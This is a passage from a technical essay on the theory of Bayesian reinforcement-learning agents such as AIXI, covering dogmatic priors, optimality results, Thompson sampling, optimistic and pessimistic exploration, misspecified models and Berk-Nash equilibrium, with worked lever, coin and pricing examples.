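The prior barely worsens the agent's forecasts of what it will observe. Every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ of its former weight, so the bound on total prediction error rises by only $\ln(2/\varepsilon)$, or 5.3 nats for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. More generally, changing the universal Turing machine behind a Solomonoff prior changes the bounds on prediction errors by a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that no similar theorem can hold for AIXI's actions.

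They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. It is based on a universal machine that uses the first $m$ bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. If bit $k$ is 1, the machine swaps the two possible actions at step $k$. All scramblings have equal weight, so the probability of each sequence of percepts is the same whatever the agent does, and every policy is Bayes-optimal.

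Priors like these look contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. One could require it to be easy to simulate on some reference machine, but choosing the reference machine raises the same problem. Such a test might not exclude much either, because the dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as "do nothing" takes few extra bits to describe. The theorem proves that these priors exist, but not how often a reasonable-looking prior has a similar effect. Milder failures can arise from ordinary priors, such as one that gives a weight of 0.1 to the idea that an untested lever pays.

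### What remains of AIXI's optimality

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher average value under the agent's own weights, which is impossible because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest.

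Leike and Hutter found that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment, there must be a history after which the two choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in that environment, so it is not at least as good as $\pi$ everywhere. Even a policy of never doing anything is therefore Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality is no reason to favour AIXI.

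In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward across environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. AIXI scores highest on this measure, but only because the measure uses the same weights as AIXI. Other weights can put it near the bottom. For example, we can construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, and every other first action leads to heaven, where the reward is always 1. If this environment has a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, and any policy that starts differently scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of universal machine. AIXI is still Bayes-optimal, so nobody who shares its prior can expect to do better with another policy.

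A further result from Hutter's 2002 paper survives for smaller classes. A policy is self-optimising if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising as well. Let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimising policy. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average loss under the prior weights, and no loss is negative, so

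$$w(\mu)\,\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big)$$

Here $V^*_\nu$ is the value of the best policy for $\nu$. If we divide both sides by the lifetime, the right side goes to zero as the lifetime grows. Since $w(\mu)$ is a fixed positive number, the Bayes-optimal policy's loss per step in the true environment must also go to zero.

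The levers meet the condition if the agent doesn't discount. Pulling B once and then always pulling the better lever never loses more than 0.6 in total, which is negligible over a long life. This is consistent with the shrinking threshold, since a Bayes-optimal agent that gives any positive weight to "B pays" will try B if its lifetime is long enough. The pair L and R fails the condition because no policy does well in both. The class of all computable environments contains both, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI. Hutter's main example of a class that meets the condition is ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent either doesn't discount or looks further and further ahead over time.

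### Agents that explore more

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current situation. The lever agent that discounts and pulls A forever fails this test, and Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI also fails it in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to discounting, which makes an agent start collecting reward before it has had time to explore enough. The agent can do better with the same models if it chooses actions by a different rule.

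Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one such rule. The agent draws one model at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, and follows the best policy for that model long enough to cover most of the reward it cares about. Then it draws again. A lever agent with a weight of 0.1 on "B pays" has a one-in-ten chance of drawing that model each time, so it eventually pulls B, and a single pull shows whether B pays.

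Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best value goes to zero for any countable class of models that contains the true environment. In his thesis, Leike explains why by sorting the models the agent might draw into three groups. Some have a best policy that is also nearly best in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can provide, and the agent discovers this when it follows their policies. The rest predict too little reward, and they become less probable when the agent draws a good model and earns more than they predicted.

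The extra exploration can lose the agent a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments with a safe lever that gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and $n$ other levers, one of which gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With a thousand such levers, a thousand pulls and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the safe lever throughout and loses 10 compared with always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

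Asymptotic optimality also doesn't rule out disaster. In the choice between L and R with equal weights, Thompson sampling ends up in hell half the time. All actions there are equally bad, so the agent is acting optimally whatever it does. Leike and colleagues say that the property should be "taken with a grain of salt" for this reason. Their proof that regret grows more slowly than time assumes that the environment allows recovery, meaning that an agent can switch to the best policy late and still get most of the value, whatever it did before. Neither of their results shows how fast the agent learns.

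Their guarantee concerns the expected gap, so the agent can keep making bad mistakes forever as long as they become rarer. A stricter version requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1. Leike and Hutter listed this as impossible, based on a proof that covers deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) then presented a randomised agent, Inq, that meets the stricter version in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Inq interrupts its pursuit of reward to explore, more often when it expects to learn more.

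Another approach is to make the agent optimistic. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe an agent with a finite list of deterministic models. The agent picks the model that allows the highest reward, regardless of its probability, and follows the best policy for that model until an observation contradicts the model. It then deletes every contradicted model and picks again. In the lever example, this agent starts with B, whatever the prior.

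Contradictions must end at some point because the list is finite. From then on, the agent receives exactly what its chosen model predicts, and the true environment, which is still on the list, can offer no more than that. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best for at most

$$|\mathcal{M}| \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

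steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of models. For a hundred models, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 4,600 steps. Unlike the guarantee for Thompson sampling, this one comes with a number. When the models are random, an observation rarely contradicts one outright, so the agent drops a model when the probability it gave to the history falls below a set fraction of the highest probability that any model gave. The guarantee then holds only with high probability, because the agent may drop the true model by bad luck. Optimism is no protection against traps either, since a model in which some untested action leads to heaven is precisely the kind of model this agent selects.

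For finite Markov decision processes, there are bounds on how fast regret grows. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, apply Thompson's rule to a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions that restarts every $\tau$ steps. At the start of each episode the agent draws a process from its posterior, and it follows the best policy for that process until the restart. Up to logarithmic factors, its expected regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order

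$$\tau S \sqrt{AT}$$

Quadrupling $T$ only doubles the bound, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero. The proof uses the fact that, given the history, the drawn process and the true one have the same probability distribution, so their best values are equal on average. Expected regret is therefore the average difference between what the drawn process predicts the agent's policy will earn and what the policy actually earns. The agent's observations reduce this error because it is following that policy, whereas an agent that rejects lever B gets no such feedback about B.

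The restarts eliminate traps, because a mistake can lose at most one episode's reward. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) removes the restarts for a related algorithm, but requires that some policy can lead from any state to any other.

### Curiosity in a world with traps

In environments without such an escape route, requiring asymptotic optimality is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will try everything. Suppose it keeps coming across a button but presses it only five times. Some computable environment matches the true one until the sixth press and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has observed nothing that distinguishes the two environments and has to do well in both, so it cannot stop at five presses. The same argument works for any number of presses and for any computable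 sequence of actions. It assumes that the true environment does not already offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had reached such a state could stop exploring.

If each attempt at some action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and there is no limit to how many it will make. Cohen and colleagues conclude that with probability 1 the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recurring opportunities to destroy itself. They count this as incapacity because any capable agent in the real world normally has such opportunities.

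The theorem gives no bound on how soon any of this happens, and it applies to agents that treat every computable environment as possible. A designer could exclude the models in which a sixth press leads to heaven, but would need a way to do this without also excluding the true model. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when it believes the risk is too high. The same calculation keeps AIXI from jumping and the lever agent from trying B.

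### Pessimism and a mentor

An agent could also learn about untested actions by watching someone else take them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose the action, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from it. In the long run, its value at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

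Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a similar agent a more cautious way of planning. The agent takes its models in descending order of posterior weight until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the policy's lowest expected reward under any of those models. This agent would not try lever B at a weight of 0.1, because the model in which B gives no reward is in the set. At each step it therefore also draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior. If the mentor's value in that draw exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

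This agent also matches its mentor in the long run and stops asking for help. It can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of ½, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event $E$ itself, even if its designers cannot describe $E$. The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Because the two make the same predictions before $E$, the ratio of their weights stays fixed at $c_E$ until then. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ is always among the models the agent considers, and any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The dogmatic prior uses a similar model, a copy of the world in which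 one untested action leads to zero reward forever, and gives it a large weight to keep the agent from trying that action. A small weight on $\mu_E$ is enough for the pessimistic agent because it plans for the worst case.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent causes $E$ without precedent is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-10}$, keeping this below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be about one part in a hundred billion. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the true environment's weight before the agent starts to act. With that weight near 1, $1-\beta$ could be about one in 100,000. The agent also avoids new events, good or bad, unless the mentor causes them first. It is only as safe as its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical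 algorithm for rich model classes.

### Where the guarantees need a true model

All of these guarantees assume some form of realizability. The proof for Thompson sampling requires that the posterior weight of the true environment never go to zero, and it divides by prior weights, so it does not cover continuous classes. The regret bound of Osband and colleagues allows a continuous prior, but it only bounds the average regret over environments drawn from that prior. The 2017 bound holds for the worst case, but only among finite processes of the required type. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, which is a strong assumption if the mentor is human.

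The dogmatic prior harms the agent whether or not one of its models is true, because the proof depends only on what the agent believes. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, however, needs a true model. If no model on its list is true, observations may contradict them one after another until the list is empty, and the algorithm then stops.

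## What happens to its beliefs when none of its models is true?

Unlike the optimistic agent, an agent that only reweights its models can usually continue updating when all of them are false, because most useful models give every percept at least a small probability. The agent can still use Bayes' rule to compare the models, and some guarantees about its predictions still hold.

### A guarantee that needs no true model

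A common score for forecasts is log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If an event occurs, a forecast of 0.9 costs 0.11 nats, a forecast of ½ costs 0.69, and a forecast of 0.01 costs 4.6. The inequality behind the bound on prediction errors holds for false models as well as true ones. Taking logarithms gives, for every model $\nu$ in the class,

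$$-\ln \xi(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + \ln \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The agent's total log loss therefore never exceeds a model's total by more than the log of one over that model's prior weight. With a thousand equally weighted models, the agent's total is at most 6.9 nats above the best model's, however long the agent runs. This bound holds for every sequence, whatever process produced it.

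The guarantee limits the agent's loss only relative to that of its best model. If that model loses 0.1 nats per step more than a perfect forecaster would, the agent may too. For the agent whose lever B alternates between 1 and 0, both models have infinite loss by the second pull, so the bound puts no limit on the agent's loss.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest thinking of the models as experts and of the weights as the agent's trust in them. Whenever an expert forecasts better than the agent, the agent trusts it more, even if none of the experts is right. By the time the agent has fallen behind an expert by the full margin, it trusts that expert completely and copies its forecasts.

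On this reading, AIXI need not assume that the world is computable. Suppose every second bit in a sequence is 1 and an uncomputable rule determines the others. No program generates the sequence, but a simple program can predict every second bit with certainty and give 0 and 1 equal probability for the rest. The total log loss of AIXI's mixture exceeds that program's by at most a constant. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI assumes all possible algorithms are computable, which is a claim about the predictors it is compared with. They add that this argument covers AIXI's predictions but not its actions.

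### The closest model

The relative bound limits the agent's losses but does not determine which models it will end up believing. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, if observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution $\mu$, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to $\mu$ in KL divergence.

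The reason is easiest to see with two models. Each observation multiplies the ratio of their weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Let $D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)$ be the KL divergence of $\nu$ from the truth for a single observation. By the law of large numbers, the log of the weight ratio, divided by the number of observations, settles at a constant:

$$\frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{w_n(\nu_1)}{w_n(\nu_2)} \;\to\; D(\mu\,\|\,\nu_2) - D(\mu\,\|\,\nu_1)$$

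Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the agent's only two models put that probability at 0.6 and 0.5. Their divergences from the truth are 0.022 and 0.082 nats per flip, so the log-odds in favour of 0.6 grow by 0.06 per flip on average. After a thousand flips, the odds are typically around $e^{60}$ to one. The agent is then practically certain of the 0.6 model, which is false but closer to the truth than the other.

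The closest model in KL divergence is not always the one a user would choose. Suppose the same coin lands on its edge once in a thousand flips. One model has the right ratio of heads to tails but gives the edge a probability of only $10^{-50}$. A rival has the right probability for the edge but treats heads and tails as equally likely. The divergences are 0.107 and 0.082, so the agent eventually settles on the rival, even though its probabilities are worse for heads and tails, which make up 999 of every thousand flips. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, attributes this to log loss, which grows without limit as the probability a model gives to an observed event approaches zero. A few outliers can therefore determine which model the agent settles on.

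Even if the agent settles on a good estimate, it may be wrong about how accurate it is. Suppose all its models assume that a measuring instrument has a noise variance of 1 and differ only in the value they give the measured quantity, but the real variance is 4. The posterior concentrates on the correct value, but the agent's 95% credible interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the correct value only about 67% of the time. This is equally true after a hundred measurements and after a million. Jewson notes that in finite-dimensional models the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a misspecified model.

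When several models are equally close to the truth, the posterior concentrates on that set, by Berk's theorem, but Berk gives an example in which it never converges to a fixed distribution over them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) later gave conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single point. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the concentration result to much larger classes of models, provided the class is not too complex and the prior puts enough weight near the closest models.

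### When observations depend on the past

An agent's percepts are rarely independent, since what it sees now usually depends on what happened before. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proves a version of Berk's result for such data. (His theory covers sequences that an observer watches without influencing them, so it leaves out the effects of an agent's own choices.)

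Shalizi replaces independence with a condition from information theory. It uses the probability that a model gives to everything observed so far, divided by the probability under the true process. The log of this ratio, divided by the number of steps, must converge to a constant, $-h(\nu)$, where $h(\nu)$ is the rate at which the model's KL divergence from the truth grows, in nats per step. The prior must give positive probability to models for which this rate is finite.

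His other conditions stop the prior from giving too much weight to models whose log ratio takes very long to settle. For any finite sequence, for example, there is a model in which that sequence repeats forever. The model that repeats the observations so far fits them perfectly and usually fails soon afterwards. If the prior gives such models enough weight, the posterior may keep favoring new ones, although each predicts very badly in the long run.

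If all the conditions hold, the weight of a model $\nu$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-t(h(\nu) - h^*)}$ after $t$ steps, where $h^*$ is the lowest rate in the class. The posterior concentrates on models with rates near $h^*$, and $h^*$ also limits how far the mixture's forecast of the next observation can remain from the true one. The conditions depend on the data as well as the prior, and Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence by restricting the prior alone. A designer who doesn't know the true process may therefore be unable to check whether they hold.

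In his main example, every model is false but the forecasts still become accurate. The data are even-length blocks of 1s separated by blocks of 0s. The models are Markov chains, each of which forecasts the next bit from the last $k$ bits, for some finite $k$. None of them is true, because after more than $k$ consecutive 1s, the last $k$ bits don't show whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. But such long runs are rare, and increasing $k$ makes the error arbitrarily small. So $h^*$ is zero, and with a suitable prior the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

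### Beliefs that never settle

The two coin sequences from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* show what happens when the central condition holds and when it fails. The agent assumes a fixed bias and forecasts with Laplace's rule. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, a bias of $\theta$ has an average log loss of

$$h(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\theta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\theta}$$

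This is lowest at $\theta = ½$, where it is 0.693 nats per flip, compared with 0.714 at $\theta = 0.6$. After a thousand flips, that small gap makes the posterior density at 0.6 about 700 million times lower than at ½. The agent becomes certain that the coin is fair, and its forecast of ½ at least never favours the wrong side.

If the flips instead come in alternating blocks of heads and tails, each twice as long as the last, the average log loss of any bias other than ½ never converges. At the end of each block, about two-thirds of all flips so far have landed on that block's side, so the agent's probability for heads keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔.

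The agent also grows more confident as its estimate swings. After 1,023 flips, it assigns about 95% probability to the bias being between 0.30 and 0.36. At the end of the next block, after 2,047 flips, that range is 0.65 to 0.69. The relative bound still holds. After $n$ flips, the agent's total log loss is within $\ln(n+1)$ nats of the best fixed bias's, a margin of 6.9 nats after 1,023 flips. But no fixed bias predicts these flips well. A rule that always predicted a repeat of the last flip would have made only nine mistakes from the second flip to the 1,023rd, and no model in the class can express that rule.

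Beliefs can also keep moving when the data are independent. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent starts with equal weight on two models, which put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Each head adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ to the log-odds in favour of the 0.6 model, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Because the coin is fair, the log-odds follow a symmetric random walk. After 10,000 flips, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of 100, so the log-odds have a standard deviation of 40.5. By then, there is about a 91% chance that the agent gives one of the models a weight above 99%, and a more than 50% chance that the odds in favour of one model exceed a hundred billion to one.

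Both models are equally far from the truth, so this confidence has no basis. It also doesn't last, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often, with probability 1. The agent keeps switching between the models forever, though it may favor one for a very long time. Before the first flip, its mixture gave heads a probability of exactly ½, which is the true probability. Bayes' rule then moves it away from that forecast, and over 10,000 flips it loses about 190 nats on average compared with a forecaster who always says ½. Its forecasts are also badly calibrated, since heads still comes up half the time when the agent gives it a probability of nearly 0.6.

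Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a similar pair of models, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and point out that misspecification slows learning even when one model is better. After fifty flips, the worse model is ahead or level about one time in ten if the true bias is 0.6, but less than one time in 10,000 if it is 0.8. Allowing every bias between the two extremes solves the problem for coins, but they show that a similar step isn't enough for more complicated models.

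An observer who sees only the agent's beliefs swinging cannot conclude that it has broken Bayes' rule. Molavi (2025) proves in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that if the prior covers every possibility in a finite or compact set, some misspecified model can account for essentially any posterior. Knowing that an agent follows Bayes' rule is therefore little help in predicting what it will come to believe, unless one also knows how its models relate to the world.

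### When more data favour worse models

In the fair-coin example, neither model is better than the other. Grünwald and van Ommen built an experiment in which one model is clearly best and a Bayesian learner still moves away from it. The learner predicts a number $Y$ from up to 50 input variables, of which only the first four matter. It averages over linear models that use the first variable, the first two, and so on, with a prior that favours fewer variables.

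The models are wrong only in assuming that the noise in $Y$ is equally large everywhere. The noise actually depends on a fair coin flip for each data point. On heads, all the inputs and $Y$ are exactly zero, without noise. On tails, the inputs are random and the noise has twice the average variance. The zero points lie exactly on the correct regression line, so they look harmless. The model with four variables contains the correct line, and it has the lowest KL divergence and squared error in the class.

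The learner nevertheless shifted its weight to models with many irrelevant variables. Over 30 runs, its squared error was about three times the lowest achievable until it had seen roughly a hundred points, and it overestimated its accuracy. It recovered later, but took longer when the class allowed 100 variables instead of 50. In a control experiment with equal noise everywhere, the learner did very well, and the extra variables made no difference.

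Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many variables the learner would never recover. Their experiments can't prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that a Bayesian learner can keep most of its weight on bad models forever in a more artificial classification problem. Neither result contradicts the theorems about the closest model, because those theorems require stricter conditions when the truth is outside the class. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause trouble, and say that whether similar failures occur with real data needs further study.

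The learner's log loss was better throughout than that of the best single model. The complex models assume too little noise, and their curves wiggle to fit the data. The curves all agree at the zero points, so the mixture's forecast there is very narrow, which greatly improves its log loss when the forecast is right. Elsewhere the curves disagree, so the forecast is wide enough to limit the damage from its wrong average. The gains at the zero points outweigh the losses elsewhere. For a single linear model, near-best log loss implies near-best squared error, but this doesn't hold for a mixture of models.

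Such a result can also be evidence that the learner's whole model class is wrong, although Bayes' rule itself only compares the models within that class. If the prior were right, the probability that the mixture would beat a model drawn from the prior by $K$ nats or more would be at most $e^{-K}$. After about 90 data points, Grünwald and van Ommen observed a lead that should have had a probability below $e^{-30}$.

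### Giving the data less weight

Their remedy is to make the learner update more slowly. It raises each model's probability for the data to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

$$w_\eta(\nu \mid h) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the learner's beliefs never change. With $\eta = 0.4$, a hundred independent observations count roughly as much as forty normally would. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior.

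Grünwald and van Ommen found that the usual Bayesian methods for learning $\eta$ don't work, because they tend to choose a value close to 1. Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each candidate value of $\eta$. For each data point, it calculates the average log loss of forecasting that point with a single model drawn at random from the tempered posterior on the earlier data. It then picks the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss. A single model can't benefit from the disagreement between models, so the total is low only if most of the weight is on models that forecast well individually. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves, SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ of about 0.4. It clearly outperformed ordinary Bayesian updating when the models were wrong, and in the main experiment it was only slightly worse when they were right.

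For the instrument whose noise variance is 4 instead of the assumed 1, $\eta = ¼$ gives the 95% range exactly the right width. But if the agent is also estimating a second quantity whose noise it has modelled correctly, the same rate makes the range for that quantity twice as wide as necessary. Jewson notes that a single learning rate can't in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter. He also reviews methods that replace log loss with a score less sensitive to outliers. This changes the model the posterior settles on.

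A fixed learning rate doesn't solve the fair-coin problem either, because it only delays the agent's overconfidence. At $\eta = 0.1$, each flip moves the log-odds by 0.0405, so they spread out as far after a million flips as they would after 10,000 with $\eta = 1$.

There is also evidence that sharpening the posterior, which makes an agent more confident than Bayes' rule allows, can improve its performance. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested a Bayesian version of the deep Q-network, which has beliefs about the value of actions rather than about the environment. It scored higher in simplified Atari games when they sharpened its posterior. They suggest poorly chosen priors and false assumptions about the distribution of errors as likely causes. Their procedure strengthens the prior along with the data, so it is not simply the reverse of tempering. Still,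 a designer who knows only that the models are wrong can't tell whether the agent should be more or less confident.

### Good predictions, wrong explanations

People often want more from a model than forecasts, such as the value of a quantity that nobody can observe directly, or what causes what. Demski and Garrabrant list both among the things that can go wrong without realizability. A model gains probability by predicting observations well, and a false model may do this by getting something else wrong.

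Suppose an agent weighs a 70-kilogram object on a scale that reads two kilograms too high, with random noise of about one kilogram. Its models differ over the object's weight, but all of them assume that the scale is right on average. After 10,000 readings, the agent gives a 95% probability to a range of about 0.04 kilograms centred near 72. Its forecasts of further readings are almost as accurate as the noise allows. If one of its models had allowed for a faulty scale, it would have remained uncertain about the weight. Without such a model, it will find a problem only when it compares the object with a known weight on a balance, and even then it may conclude that the balance is faulty if its models allow for that.

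Causes can be just as hard to identify. Suppose a hidden timer switches two lamps on and off together, and the agent's models contain no timer. In one model the first lamp controls the second, and in the other the second controls the first. Both can forecast the lamps equally well, so the agent may keep its prior weights on them indefinitely while remaining certain that one lamp controls the other. If one model fits the lamps' occasional flicker better by 0.001 nats per observation, then 10,000 observations typically give it odds of about 22,000 to one over the other. The agent is then confident about which lamp controls which, although unscrewing either lamp would not affect the other.

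## Can the agent's own actions hide a model's errors?

The agent with the two lamps could discover its mistake by unscrewing one of them. But it uses its models to decide whether to run that experiment, and if they predict no benefit from knowing which lamp controls the other, it will leave both alone. Someone who only watches a sequence sees the same data whatever they believe, but an agent's beliefs determine its actions, which determine what it observes. A false model can therefore last because the agent that holds it doesn't take the actions that would produce evidence against it.

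### A lever that pays from the second pull

Suppose the agent faces its original ten-pull problem, with a weight of ½ on each of its two models of lever B, but neither model is true because B pays 0 on the first pull and 1 on every later pull.

As before, the agent pulls B first. It receives 0, rules out the model in which B pays, and pulls A nine times, for a total of 5.4. It could have earned 9 by pulling B every time, and it would have earned 6.0 if it had never tried B. With a thousand pulls, it would earn 599.4 out of a possible 999.

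After the first pull, the agent expects 0.6 from each pull of A and receives 0.6. The surviving model gave every percept in this history a probability of 1, so even the true model could not have predicted the history better. The agent's total log loss is the 0.69 nats from the first pull.

One more pull of B would expose the error, but the agent expects to lose 0.6 by pulling B again. When B alternated between 1 and 0, the first pull gave 1, so the agent pulled B again and got a reward that contradicted its model. An agent takes the actions its models rate highly, so it is more likely to notice when a model overrates an action than when a model underrates one.

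This can happen even if the agent isn't certain. Suppose its two models gave B a 0.99 and a 0.01 chance of paying on each pull. After the first pull, its weight on the better-paying model would be 0.01, and it would need a weight of roughly 0.14 to try B again with nine pulls left. Two forced pulls of B would change the odds to 99 to 1 in favour of that model, so a rule that sometimes picks a lever at random would eventually correct this agent. Unlike the agent whose prior kept it from ever trying B, this one tried B once and drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

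### Berk-Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium is a situation where everyone acts optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about the consequences of the actions people take but may be wrong about other actions. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) extends this idea to agents whose models are all false, and who may be wrong even about the results of actions they take regularly.

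Suppose an agent faces the same choice again and again, and the environment responds to each action with fixed probabilities. Let $\pi(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$, let $\mu(\cdot \mid a)$ be the true probabilities of what follows, and let $\nu(\cdot \mid a)$ be the probabilities in one of its models. The model's misfit is

$$K(\pi, \nu) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, D\big(\mu(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,\nu(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

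This misfit is the KL divergence from Berk's theorem, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. The best-fitting models for $\pi$ are those with the lowest misfit. A model can be very wrong about an action the agent never takes and still be among the best-fitting.

The behaviour $\pi$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief that puts all its weight on the best-fitting models for $\pi$ makes every action in $\pi$ optimal. The behaviour affects which data the agent sees, the data determine which models fit best, and the behaviour is optimal under a belief in those models. In a Nash equilibrium, the beliefs must be correct, not just best-fitting.

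Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes and the models meet some conditions, mainly that at least one model gives every possible observation a positive probability. They also show that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their proof covers agents that maximise only the current reward and whose payoffs vary slightly at random, and later work covers agents that plan ahead. These results don't guarantee that behaviour will settle. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that the stable outcomes of many such learning processes are Berk-Nash equilibria, or a narrower set of them.

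### A seller with the wrong demand curve

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 units at the high price, with a standard deviation of 1 at each price. The seller assumes that average sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$. The true averages fit $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, but the seller considers only values of $a$ from 33 to 40 and $b$ from 3 to 3.5.

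| | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 68 | 20 |
| Predicted after always charging 2 | 68 | 100 |
| Predicted after always charging 10 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| Predicted in equilibrium | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the seller always charges 2, the line with $a = 40$ and $b = 3$ fits its sales perfectly. That line also predicts ten sales at a price of 10, so the seller raises its price. If it always charges 10, several lines fit perfectly, and all of them predict much higher revenue at a price of 2, so the seller returns to 2.

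In the only equilibrium, the seller charges a price of 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and a price of 10 in the other. The best-fitting line then has $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$, which makes the two prices look equally good. The seller can reach this mixture without deliberately randomising, because its estimates make 10 look better when it has charged 2 more than 35 times as often as 10, and make 2 look better when it has charged 2 less than 35 times as often.

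This seller does see evidence against its model. Whenever it charges 10, it expects to sell 6.7 units but sells about 2, an error of more than four standard deviations. It can't correct the error because a steeper line would fit its many low-price sales worse, and the true line isn't among those it considers. Its average revenue is still 66.7, exactly as predicted, because it overestimates revenue at the high price and underestimates it at the low price, and the two errors cancel. The mistake costs it only about 2% of the best possible revenue.

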